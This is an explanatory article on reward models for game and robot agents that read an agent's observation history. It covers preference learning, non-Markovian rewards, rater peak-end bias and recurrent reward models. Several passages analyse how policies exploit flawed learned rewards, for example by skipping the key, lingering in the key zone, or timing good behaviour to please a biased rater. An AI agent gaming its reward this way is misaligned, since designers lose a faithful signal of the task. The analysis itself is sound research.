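# Reward models that read an agent's observation history

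## Rewards, observations and histories

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward for how well it did, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so that high rewards become more common. In chess, a programmer can write the reward down as one point for a win. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for "play like a good teammate" or "clear the table without banging the plates". For such tasks, researchers collect human judgements of the agent's behaviour and fit a function that reproduces them. This function, called the reward model, then supplies the reward.

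Reward models for embodied agents (game characters, robots and anything else that moves through a space) have mostly scored one moment at a time, but the people whose judgements they imitate watch a stretch of behaviour and remember how it began. A reward model can also take earlier behaviour into account by reading the observation history, which is everything the agent has observed since the episode started.

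### A character in a game

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) wanted a character in Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game for two teams of four, to run from its starting point to a particular one of three launch pads, a trip of about ten seconds. They first trained the character's policy by imitation, on recordings of human play, to predict what a person would do next with the controller. A character trained this way plays like the people in the recordings, including bad players and those with other goals, so the researchers fitted a reward model to comparisons between recorded runs and used its scores to train the policy further.

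At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, here a video frame, ten of which arrive per second, and sends an action $a_t$, here a setting of twelve buttons and two joysticks. The full sequence of observations and actions is a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is a segment. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Many researchers discount it, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten frames per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for only 37% of its undiscounted value.

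### From comparisons to scores

People are bad at giving a clip of behaviour a consistent mark out of ten and much better at saying which of two clips they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the standard recipe on this. Their raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the reward model had to predict the choices through the Bradley-Terry model:

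$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of clip A. Suppose A's three steps score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and B's three steps score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 would give 95%. The Elo system in chess also converts a gap in rating points into a chance of winning.

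Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap between the clips' scores.

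The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so adding 5 to every step of both clips changes no prediction. Reordering the steps of clip A so that the scores run 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 also changes no prediction, which is a problem because a rater may care a great deal about which step came first. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, attribute this to the assumptions that the reward at a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally in the total. Christiano and colleagues relaxed the first assumption for Atari games by giving the reward model the last four observations, and in a footnote they suggest a recurrent network over the whole sequence for environments that the agent can only partly observe.

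### The Markov property and what a frame leaves out

A description of the world has the Markov property if also knowing the past would not improve your predictions. A photograph of a chessboard almost has this property, but White may castle only if the king has not yet moved, and the photograph does not show whether it has. With a note about castling rights and a few other things, it would have the property. Researchers call such a description a state. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Most standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the problem is one.

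A frame of Bleeding Edge shows only part of the game's state, a condition called partial observability, because the player steers a camera that follows the character from behind and the frame leaves out whatever is outside its view. McCallum explained that if an agent acts only on its current percepts, and two situations look the same but call for different actions, it must get one of them wrong. Some memory may not help either, if it does not reach back to the moment that distinguished the two situations. Jelley and colleagues gave their policy the latest 32 frames, about three seconds, to bring its input closer to a true state, and they note that a longer context window requires more computation.

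### Why a reward may depend on the past

Partial observability is one reason a reward model may need history. Suppose a designer wants a teammate that retreats from stronger opponents. The current frame shows the character sprinting across an empty courtyard, but two seconds ago an opponent was visible at the left edge of the picture, before the camera turned away. A rater who watched the clip approves, but a reward model that reads only the last frame cannot tell a retreat from aimless running.

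Another reason to read the history is that some goals concern order, count or duration. A complete dump of the game's memory at this instant would include the opponent in the courtyard, which is enough to tell whether the sprint was a retreat. But it would not show whether the character visited the left launch pad before the right one, or has held the bridge for thirty seconds, unless a programmer had stored that information. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for coffee beforehand. It also describes rewards for reaching a goal the first time only, for reaching it at most once every $k$ steps, and for reaching several goals in a set sequence. The paper calls this kind of problem a decision process with non-Markovian reward. The state transitions are still Markovian,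 but the reward is a function of the whole history.

The remaining reason is that human raters do not judge an experience by adding up their impressions of it. According to the peak-end rule, their judgment afterwards depends heavily on the most intense moment and the last one. In *Peak-End Effects on Player Experience in Casual Games* (2016), Gutwin, Rooke and colleagues tested this with a tile-matching game of fifteen screens. They made two versions with equal total difficulty, one with the easy screens in the middle and at the end, and the other with the hard screens there. Twelve people compared the two versions twice each, and in 18 of the 24 comparisons they said they would rather repeat the version with the easy middle and end. The effect was weaker in two other games. In a game of clicking on germs the count was 15 of 24, which chance could easily produce, and in a shooting game the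 order made no reliable difference to which version people wanted to replay.

Those people were playing, whereas raters watch, so a 1993 experiment described in *From Experience to Memory* is closer to the rater's job. Viewers of short film clips moved a slider to record their feelings as they watched, then rated each clip as a whole. The peak and the end of the slider record predicted the overall rating best. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research on this peak-end effect and found it large, robust and stronger than the effect of an experience's duration or beginning. However, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the effect weakens after some weeks and in low-key everyday episodes, where people's ratings of a whole day followed the average of its moments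 and depended little on how it ended.

This is probably not much of a concern when collecting preferences over game clips of one or two seconds, which hardly have room for a peak. It seems a real concern for clips of a minute, and the delay before judging does not protect against it, since Christiano and colleagues' raters typically answered in three to five seconds. Recency, the tendency to weigh the latest events most because they are freshest in memory, would have the same effect. A teammate that ignores you for a whole match and revives you just before the end may get a better rating than it earned.

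Researchers have started to build such assumptions into their methods. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) deals with people who step in to correct a robot. One of its two hypotheses is that the value people see in the robot's behaviour rises to a peak and then falls until they intervene; the other is that it falls throughout. *PREFAB* (2026) uses the peak-end rule to decide which moments people should annotate for emotion, but notes that it is not obvious what counts as a peak or an end in a continuous episode with overlapping events.

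### A hidden state that accumulates

One formula covers all of these cases, or nearly. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the return that a person assigns to a trajectory as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The trajectory has $T$ steps, $s_t$ is the visible state, and $h$ is the hidden state, a running summary of the past that starts at a fixed value $h_0$. At each $t$, the function $\delta$ updates the summary with the current step, $R$ computes the reward from the updated summary, and then the environment advances. The index $t+1$ reflects this order.

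Their Key task is the simplest example of the formula. The agent moves around a square, and its visible state is only its position. The hidden state $h$ starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent enters the key zone. The reward at each step is $h$ if the agent is in the treasure zone and 0 otherwise. An agent that picks up the key at step 30 and stands on the treasure for the last 40 steps of a 100-step episode earns 40. An agent that skips the key and spends the same 40 steps on the same spot earns 0, even though the two agents' visible states are identical during those steps.

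Sometimes $h$ must hold more than a single yes-or-no bit. In the Timer task, $h$ counts steps, and the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step up to the fiftieth step and +1 per step afterwards. In the Charger task, $h$ grows by 0.02 for each step the agent spends in a charging zone, up to a maximum of 1, and the treasure gives a reward of $h$ per step. If the walk between the zones takes ten steps, the agent's best strategy is to charge for 45 steps and collect for 45, for a total reward of 40.5.

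The peak-end rule also fits the formula, though less obviously. Suppose a rater's momentary impressions are 1, 1, 2, 8 for one clip and 8, 2, 1, 1 for another. Both add up to 12, so a model that sums them predicts that the rater is equally likely to prefer either clip. A rater who averages the peak and the end gives the clips 8 and 4.5. To write this verdict as a sum of rewards, let $h$ hold the highest impression so far, the current verdict (the average of that peak and the latest impression), and the verdict one step earlier. The reward is the change in the verdict. The rewards are then 1, 0, 1 and 6 for the first clip and 8, −3, −0.5 and 0 for the second, which add up to 8 and 4.5.

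Early and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether $h$ is in the world or in the rater's head. They require that $h$ not influence which states come next, though it may depend on past states and actions. A key that only makes the treasure valuable meets this requirement, but a key that also opens a door does not. The opponent behind the camera, who may come back and attack, strictly doesn't meet it either. When the agent has only frames, a model can use the past to estimate where that opponent is, but the estimate can be wrong. The "nearly" above therefore refers to partial observability. For goals that depend on the order of events and for biased raters, the formula is exact, provided that the next visible state depends only on the current visible state and action.

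The formula does not determine whether an agent should be trained to please a biased rater, saving its best behaviour for the end of the clip, or whether the bias should be removed first. Early and colleagues leave this open, but they argue that the reward model has to represent the bias in either case. That seems right, because removing the bias requires a model of it.

### Giving the summary to the policy

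In the Key task, a policy that reads only the agent's position cannot learn from its input why reaching the treasure sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes the effect of this limitation in the coffee example. Depending on how often people ask for coffee and how much effort it takes to make, the robot may learn to make it always or never, regardless of requests.

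The remedy is state augmentation, which treats the pair $(s_t, h_t)$ as the new state and so gives the policy $h_t$ as an extra input. The reward at step $t$ depends on $s_t$, $a_t$ and $h_{t+1}$, and $\delta$ computes $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$, so the pair and the action determine the reward. They also determine the probabilities for the next pair, because $s_{t+1}$ depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The reward is therefore Markovian again, and the standard algorithms apply.

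The hard part is finding a small $h$. Using the entire history always works in principle, but an agent with five actions can produce about $10^{70}$ different action sequences in 100 steps, though the Key task needs only one bit. Bacchus and colleagues thought that designing a compact summary by hand took considerable cleverness. Their method starts from a reward written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a request came earlier", and automatically adds to each state just the part of the history that the reward depends on. Somebody still has to write the reward down. Gaon and Brafman removed that requirement for a class of simple rewards. Their agent records which histories earned a reward and infers from them a small machine whose current state serves as $h$. A reward model learned from human judgements has to learn both $R$ and $\delta$ from the data.

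### Why language models have it easier

Language models are trained in much the same way. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the correspondence: the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The one large difference is that a chatbot's reward model normally reads the whole prompt and the whole answer, so if the answer contradicts its own opening paragraph, the reward model has both passages. It still doesn't observe the reader's changing mood, and the paper's theory is built around such unobserved internal states.

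An embodied agent's record is incomplete even when all of it is kept, because each frame shows the view from one place in one direction. The record is also long, since ten minutes of Bleeding Edge at ten frames per second is 6,000 frames. The policy that Jelley and colleagues trained reads 32 frames at a time.

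## What a reward model loses when it sees one frame

A reward model for an embodied agent needs the least compute when it reads only the current frame. But it then has to give that frame the same score whatever happened before. When the right score depends on the history, the model's score can only be a compromise between the scores that would be right for different histories.

### The best single-frame score is an average

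Suppose that a person or a simulator has scored every step of the training episodes. Take all the steps that show the same frame $o$. Their scores $y$ may differ, because different histories led to that frame, but the model must return one number $v$ for all of them. Its average squared error on these steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[(v-y)^2 \mid o] = (v-\bar y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid o)$$

where $\bar y$ is the average score of the steps. The choice of $v$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $v=\bar y$. Minimising squared error therefore produces a model that returns the average score of all the histories ending in the frame, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. The variance remains, and neither a bigger network nor more data of the same kind will reduce it.

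Suppose that in the Key task data, the agent had the key in 60% of the steps it spent on the treasure, so those steps had a reward of 1 and the rest had a reward of 0. The model then returns 0.6 for every frame of the agent on the treasure, a reward that none of those steps had. Its average squared error on those frames is 0.24, compared with 0.40 if it always returned 1 and 0.60 if it always returned 0.

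A model trained to minimize absolute error instead learns to predict the median, which is 1 here, so it gives full reward for the treasure regardless of the key. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the absolute error of any model that reads only the instruction and the current frame. If a scene occurs equally often at two points of a task that are $\delta$ apart in progress, the average error on it is at least $\delta/2$. One of the paper's test tasks is to press a button eight times. If the frames before each press look alike, the true progress is 0%, 12.5%, 25% and so on up to 87.5%, and the best constant estimate is off by 25 percentage points on average.

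A model can also output a distribution, in this example 40% for a reward of 0 and 60% for a reward of 1. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots, because averaging two plausible stages of a task can give a value that belongs to neither. Reinforcement learning needs one number, so the method takes the peak nearest to its previous estimate, which requires a small amount of memory. On a bottle-scanning task where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, this gave an average error of 3.3% of the task, compared with 6.0% when taking the median of the same distributions.

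### The treasure without the key

Episodes of the Key task last 100 steps. An agent that goes straight to the treasure and arrives at step 20 stands on it for 80 steps, so the model gives it a total reward of 80 × 0.6 = 48, although its true return is 0. An agent that fetches the key first and arrives at step 50 gets only 50 × 0.6 = 30 from the model, although its true return is 50. A policy that maximises the model's score will therefore skip the key.

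The agent that arrives earlier scores higher as long as the key was held in any share of the treasure steps above zero. If that share were 90% instead of 60%, the two scores would be 72 and 45. Retraining the model on the new policy's behaviour doesn't help. Suppose the original data had 10,000 treasure steps, 6,000 of them with the key, and the new policy adds 100 episodes containing 8,000 treasure steps without it. The share drops to a third and the scores to 27 and 17. After enough rounds of retraining, the model gives almost no reward for the treasure, but it never gives more reward for fetching the key. A key icon in the corner of the screen would help, since the frame would then show whether the agent has the key.

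### When raters score only whole trajectories

When a rater gives one score to a whole episode, the rater doesn't identify which steps earned it. The single-frame model must assign rewards to individual frames so that the rewards in each episode add up to its score, and the solution is no longer the average of the step rewards. The model can reward any frame that tends to appear in good episodes.

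Suppose the data contain equal numbers of three kinds of episode:

- 5 steps in the key zone and then 30 on the treasure, for a return of 30
- 5 steps in the key zone and then 60 on the treasure, for a return of 60
- no key and 60 steps on the treasure, for a return of 0

The agent again has the key in 60% of the treasure steps. If, for simplicity, all frames outside the two zones score zero, the rewards that minimise the squared error of the totals are 8 per step in the key zone and 1/9 per step on the treasure.

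| Behaviour | True return | Model score, every step labelled | Model score, only totals labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the treasure, 80 steps there | 0 | 48 | 8.9 |
| 5 steps in the key zone, then 50 on the treasure | 50 | 30 | 45.6 |
| 85 steps in the key zone | 0 | 0 | 680 |

The model trained on totals ranks the two ordinary routes correctly because it treats the key zone as a sign of a good episode. But it rewards every step the agent spends in the key zone, so a policy trained on these scores for long enough will probably learn to walk there and stay.

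Early and colleagues' Markovian baseline learns from whole-trajectory scores in this way. Learning from preferences between segments is similarly difficult because the Bradley-Terry formula also works on sums, and Kim and colleagues' AntMaze and backflip experiments are relevant here. A model with memory still has some of the same difficulty. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward* that a failed robot run may keep part of its progress, while a successful one may include drops and recoveries, so a verdict on the whole run doesn't show when progress rose or fell.

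### What one frame leaves out

The key is only one kind of missing information. A single frame can also hide the following:

- Order: Kausik and colleagues describe a combination lock that clicks at each digit only if all the digits so far are correct. A picture of the dial on the right third digit doesn't show whether the first two were right.
- Count: the frame before the third press of a button looks like the frame before the seventh.
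- Duration: a plug that touches the socket for a second is lining up, and one that has touched it for twenty seconds is stuck. Nie and colleagues give their model a short visual history as context for telling stalls from losses of progress.
- Direction of motion: a half-open drawer may be opening or closing, and a cup just below the gripper may be about to rise or already falling.
- Objects out of view: a cup in a closed cupboard is invisible, and so is damage from which the agent has turned its camera away. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks the robot must move a red block to a green mat and back to where it came from, and once the block is on the green mat, no frame shows where that was.
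- Cause: a frame of a captured bridge in a team game doesn't show who captured it, so the model also pays an idle agent whose teammates did the work. One component of Zhang and colleagues' system compares the current frame with one from the start of the step and rejects any outcome that was already there.

A second camera may help with the hidden cup. It does nothing for the combination lock.

### Experiments with camera images

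In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple single-frame model. It takes two camera images of the same moment, one from the robot's gripper, and a sentence describing the goal, then returns a score. The training data came from 24 simulated tasks involving doors, drawers, taps and similar objects, where the simulator computes a reward at every step. The model had to predict which of two moments had the higher reward.

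The reward model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. Its accuracy dropped for larger differences, which should be the easiest to rank. The researchers attribute this to their expert controllers, which switched to random actions as soon as they had solved a task, so two moments could look similar but have very different rewards. The model could not, for example, identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper.

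Krack and colleagues list as a limitation that their model can give identical images the same reward even when a relevant part of the state differs. They added the model's score to a plain success reward in a form that is guaranteed not to change the best policy if the score depends on the full state. A score based on images loses that guarantee. They write that a memory, or access to the whole trajectory, would make the approach sound again. In their tasks the two cameras usually show the entire scene, so the practical effect was probably small.

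*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a direct comparison of one frame with several. It fine-tunes a vision-language model, a network that reads images and text, to predict progress in robot manipulation on a scale from 0 to 1. Its data consist of 26,579 episodes, including collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. The average error was 0.096 with the current frame alone, and 0.088, 0.081 and 0.086 with one, two and three earlier frames added.

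Two earlier frames thus removed about a sixth of the error. This makes sense because in these data the correct score declines gradually after an object falls, and one picture of the object on the table doesn't show how long it has been there. Including failed episodes in the training data helped much more. Without them, the error of the two-frame version rose from 0.081 to 0.131. Fang and colleagues suggest that the third frame added redundant or noisy information, though the difference it made is small enough that it could also be chance.

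How far back the frames reach also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues gave a model four sets of camera images at a time as a robot turned and pushed parcels. They varied only the time between the four sets. When the sets spanned a tenth of a second, which is little better than a single frame, the average error was 1.49% of the task. It fell to 1.20% with a span of one second and 1.14% with three seconds. A recurrent memory, which updates a running summary at each frame, reached 1.10%.

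Wide gaps between frames can also reduce accuracy, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SARM* with a robot that folds T-shirts. Their model reads the first frame of the episode plus eight later ones. With the eight frames one second apart, it correctly classified the outcomes of 35 of 36 real robot runs. With half-second gaps it got 27 right, because the window covered too little time. With two-second gaps it got 28 right, and the researchers think it missed important states between frames. With four frames spread over the usual eight seconds, it got 30 right.

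Results are mixed for models that judge video more generally. *WorldGym* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged robot runs much less accurately from the first and last frames than from the whole video. In *VideoRewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on video understanding, one model's accuracy rose from 52% with a single frame to 63% with 64 frames. Others gained little, and one was 6% less accurate on safety questions when given 64 frames instead of 2.

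### Why extra frames may not help

All of these comparisons use tasks in which a single frame reveals a good deal. Zhang and colleagues instead hand-picked 24 robot tasks in which the current frame is not enough to judge progress, and tested five existing progress models on 120 episodes. Even models that read or retrieved frames from the entire history did badly, with average errors between 15.6 and 31.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When the researchers replaced the overall instruction with one for the current step that included the missing fact, such as which mat the block came from, the errors fell by 77% to 82%.

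That figure probably overstates the value of the missing fact. In this run the researchers also gave each model the correct boundaries of every step and its true position in the task, which rules out most large errors. When each step's estimate had to start from the model's own estimate for the end of the previous step, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%. Since the models still did better with the fact, they evidently did not make full use of the frames they already had.

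Many reward models read only a sample of the history, so they can miss the decisive moment. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the moment lasts $L$ frames out of $t$, and the model receives $B$ frames drawn at random, the chance of missing it is $(1-L/t)^B$. A model that reads eight frames from a 600-frame episode misses a 10-frame button press 87% of the time.

A model may also ignore the order of the frames it receives. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests video reward models on pairs of videos that differ in one respect. When only the frame order differed, six of nine models did no better than chance. The best reached 60.8%, and human raters reached 100%. These models judge videos in general, not robots specifically, but a robot reward model with the same weakness would score a drawer opening and a drawer closing alike.

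### The case for one frame

Single-frame models are small and fast. The image encoder in Krack and colleagues' model has 21 million parameters, and they intend the model to directly replace a hand-written reward function, which the training loop calls at every step. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also give low delay and easy use during a task as the main advantages of reading one observation. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) describes processing long videos as computationally prohibitive for real-world use. The extra computation is a weaker objection to short histories, because a model with a fixed image encoder can encode each frame once and keep the result.

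The argument from data seems stronger to me than the one from cost, if only because robot episodes are expensive to collect.

Krack and colleagues got enough data from 770 trajectories because any two moments from the same task can form a training pair, which gave them more than 4 billion pairs of images. A model that read whole histories would have had only 770 separate histories to learn from.

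A single-frame model also cannot pick up irrelevant facts about the past. Many researchers label progress by elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through a demonstration gets 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that this could give the same flattened T-shirt any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. A single-frame model averages over these histories, which is roughly what a designer wants here. A model with memory could instead learn to track elapsed time, which Chen and colleagues guarded against by marking the position of only the first frame in the sequence. Their main remedy was to label progress by the stage of the task instead of elapsed time.

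Memory may add little when the cameras already show everything relevant. Extra views also stop helping at some point. When Chen and colleagues added wrist cameras to a camera above the table, the number of correctly classified runs stayed at 35 of 36.

Some tasks that need memory can be split into steps that don't. Krack and colleagues suggest changing the goal description over time. In the Key task, the description would be "go to the key" and then "go to the treasure". A single-frame model can score each step, as long as something else keeps track of when to switch.

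Anyone with step-by-step reward labels can check whether a task needs a reward model that reads history. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) defines a reward conflict as two steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. Its algorithm looks for the smallest hidden state that separates all such pairs, starting with two values and adding another whenever conflicts remain. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so a check on images would have to look for near-duplicates. The result also depends on which agents produced the data. If every recorded agent fetched the key, the treasure always gave a reward of 1, and the data contain no conflict.

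## Recurrent reward models learned from whole-trajectory scores

A single-frame model that learns from whole-episode scores may reward the key zone instead of the treasure, because it has no better way to give good episodes high totals. A model with memory can fit the totals exactly by giving 1 for each step on the treasure after the agent gets the key and 0 for each step there before that. But many other sets of step rewards have the same totals, so a model can predict every episode's score correctly and still give the policy the wrong rewards. Early and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained recurrent reward models on scored episodes.

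### Multiple instance learning

A hospital may know that a tissue slide contains a tumour although nobody has marked the patches that show it. Multiple instance learning is the branch of machine learning for such data. In its terms, the slide is a bag and the patches are instances. Only the bag has a label, and the aim is a model that can also label the instances. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, so the bag's label is the maximum of the instance labels.

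Early and colleagues noticed that learning rewards from scored episodes has the same structure. The trajectory is the bag, each step is an instance, the return is the bag's label, and the step rewards are the missing instance labels. Unlike a tumour label, though, the return is a sum. The steps also come in a fixed order, and the reward for one step can depend on earlier steps through the hidden state $h$. Training minimises the total squared error of the predicted returns:

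$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat G_i-G_i\big)^2,\qquad \hat G_i=\sum_{t} r'_{i,t}$$

Here $G_i$ is the score of the $i$-th of $N$ trajectories, $r'_{i,t}$ is the reward that the model gives to step $t$ of that trajectory, and $\hat G_i$ is the return it predicts. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the reward function, the rule that updates the hidden state, and the hidden state's initial value. If a trajectory has a score of 40 and the model's step rewards add up to 37, the penalty is 9, whichever steps are wrong. A 100-step trajectory provides only one equation for 100 unknown rewards.

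### Four architectures

Each of the four models starts with a feature extractor, a small network that turns the current step into a list of numbers (32 in the simpler tasks). Each ends with a head network that outputs a single number. The models differ in what the head reads and what its output represents.

In the **instance-space network**, the head takes the features of one step and outputs that step's reward, and the model sums these rewards to predict the return. This is the ordinary Markovian reward model.

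**Embedding-space LSTM.** A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that reads the steps one at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old content it keeps and how much of the new step it adds, so the LSTM is a learned version of $\delta$. After the last step, the head predicts the return from the hidden state.

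This design comes from earlier work on multiple instance learning, and it has no step rewards. Early and colleagues extracted them after training by applying the head to the hidden state after every step. That gives a series of return predictions $g'_t$, and the reward is the change from one to the next:

$$r'_t = g'_t - g'_{t-1}, \qquad g'_0 = 0$$

If the prediction goes from 10 to 14, the step gets a reward of 4. But training only checks the head's output after the last step, so the prediction at step 50 of a 100-step episode need not be a sensible running total.

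In the **instance-space LSTM**, the head's output at each step is the reward itself, and the model sums these outputs to predict the return. Every step reward enters the objective, so training adjusts each one directly. However, the head still reads only the hidden state, which must therefore carry the details of the current step as well as the relevant past. In the Key task, the hidden state has to encode both whether the agent has the key and whether the agent is on the treasure.

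The instance-space LSTM with a skip connection passes the current step's features directly to the head, along with the hidden state. The hidden state then only needs to hold information missing from the current step's features. In the Key task, this information is one bit.

Early and colleagues considered transformers, which let every step draw directly on other steps, but thought them a poor fit because they carry no hidden state forward in time. The policy can also take an LSTM's hidden state as the extra input that state augmentation requires.

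### Five tasks with known rewards

The tests used the Timer, Key and Charger tasks and two others, Moving and Lunar Lander. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step inside it. The agent's position doesn't show where the zone is, but the number of elapsed steps does. Lunar Lander, a modified version of a standard spacecraft-control game, has episodes of 500 steps. The craft earns rewards for resting on a landing pad, and after 50 steps there it must take off and hover above the pad to earn more.

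A program, rather than a person, scored each episode by computing its return from the true reward function, and the models learned from those returns alone. The researchers used the true step rewards only to check the models afterwards. For each of the four navigation tasks, they collected 5,000 episodes of random movement, filtered so that the outcomes varied. For Lunar Lander, they took 9,762 episodes from agents that were learning the task from the true reward. They limited the LSTM's hidden state to two numbers, which they knew were enough for every task and which they could plot.

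The table gives the mean squared errors on test episodes. For Lunar Lander, the returns are divided by 100, and the reward errors are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Task | Error in | No memory | Embedding-space LSTM | Instance-space LSTM | With skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | return | 130.8 | 3.151 | 7.313 | 0.605 |
| | reward | 0.217 | 101.8 | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| Moving | return | 22.24 | 13.04 | 11.13 | 5.307 |
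| | reward | 0.068 | 3.033 | 0.069 | 0.026 |
| Key | return | 7.764 | 0.360 | 0.488 | 0.391 |
| | reward | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Charger | return | 7.783 | 0.689 | 0.628 | 0.125 |
| | reward | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | return | 2.297 | 0.416 | 1.223 | 0.501 |
| | reward | 7.484 | 120.2 | 9.336 | 7.365 |

Memory makes the return predictions much more accurate. On Key, the squared error falls from 7.764 without memory to 0.391 with the skip-connection model, so the typical error falls from about 2.8 points to 0.6. On Timer, the typical error falls from about 11 points to 0.8.

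On Timer, the embedding-space LSTM is typically off by less than 2 points on the return of a whole episode but by about 10 points on the reward of a single step, even though the true reward is always −1, 0 or 1. Its average squared error on step rewards is 101.8, while predicting 0 for every step would give an error of at most 1. The average covers ten training runs and has a standard error of 60, so a few runs with very large errors probably account for much of it. But the same architecture also predicts step rewards least accurately on Moving, Charger and Lunar Lander.

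The plain instance-space LSTM predicts returns much better than the memoryless network on all five tasks, but it predicts the reward at each step no better on Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander. The skip-connection model has the lowest reward error on all five tasks, though its lead over the memoryless network on Lunar Lander is well within the noise.

The Lunar Lander figures also somewhat overstate the models' performance. They cover only the best five of ten training runs for each architecture, because many runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. The researchers picked the best runs by their reward error, which a designer with only human scores could not measure. The stuck models tended to predict more negative rewards, which never occur in this task, and offset them with positive rewards that were too large. Agents trained on the skip-connection model still did better than agents trained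 on the other two LSTMs.

### Swapped labels

Early and colleagues swapped the scores of randomly chosen training episodes to imitate unreliable raters. Swapping preserves the distribution of scores and never produces an impossible score. They raised the share of swapped scores from zero to a half on the four navigation tasks. The skip-connection model remained the best predictor of returns and rewards in most cases. On every measure except Timer's reward error, it outperformed the memoryless network trained on perfect scores until at least 30% of its own training scores were swapped.

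This result is encouraging for careless mistakes, but human raters also make systematic ones, such as giving too much weight to the end of a clip. Random swaps don't imitate these, and a recurrent model would probably fit them as if they were part of the task.

### Inside the hidden state

The hidden state has only two numbers, so each step of an episode can be plotted as a point on a plane. On Timer, the skip-connection model arranged the points along a curve in order of time, with few points around step 50, where the treasure's reward changes sign. On Key, it separated the steps before the agent collected the key from the steps after. It also separated episodes by the agent's starting position, which does not affect the reward.

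Early and colleagues then wrote test trajectories by hand and tracked the hidden state through each one. On Charger, they could read the charge level from the hidden state, even when the agent moved in and out of the charging zone.

One of the Key trajectories exposed a serious failure. The agent goes to the treasure without the key and stays there until the end, for a true return of 0. The hidden state correctly starts in the region for "no key, on the treasure", but gradually drifts into the region for "key, on the treasure". The model then rewards the agent for waiting. A policy trained on this reward could learn the same exploit as with a single-frame model, except that the reward would come after a delay.

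The researchers attribute this to their training data. They made sure that many episodes included time on the treasure with the key, but not that any included a long stay without it. The agent therefore almost always had the key during long stays, and the model learned that correlation. The researchers suggest adding episodes with long stays without the key to the training set. To do this, a designer would have to anticipate the failure or find it by watching a policy exploit it.

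On Lunar Lander, the learned reward was higher in the upper half of the hover zone than in the lower half, though the true reward was the same throughout. It also gave some reward along a path from the pad up to the zone. Early and colleagues regard these errors as improvements because they guide the craft upwards and keep it away from the lower edge, where it could easily drop out of the zone.

### Different step rewards with the same return

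Harmful and helpful errors can both survive training because the returns don't determine the step rewards. Take any function $\varphi$ of the hidden state and add $\varphi(h_{t+1})-\varphi(h_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole episode, the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\varphi(h_{t+1})-\varphi(h_t)\big]=\varphi(h_T)-\varphi(h_0)$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If $\varphi$ has the same value at the start and end of every episode, no return changes. Neither does the training error. The hidden state can make such a $\varphi$ possible by including a step count, which the LSTM learned to keep in the Timer task.

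In a five-step version of the Key task, an agent that picks up the key at step 2 and stands on the treasure at steps 4 and 5 gets true rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If $\varphi$ is 3 while the agent has the key and the episode is still running, and 0 otherwise, the rewards become 0, 3, 0, 1, −2, which also add up to 2. An agent that picks up the key and never reaches the treasure gets 0, 3, 0, 0, −3, for the correct total of 0.

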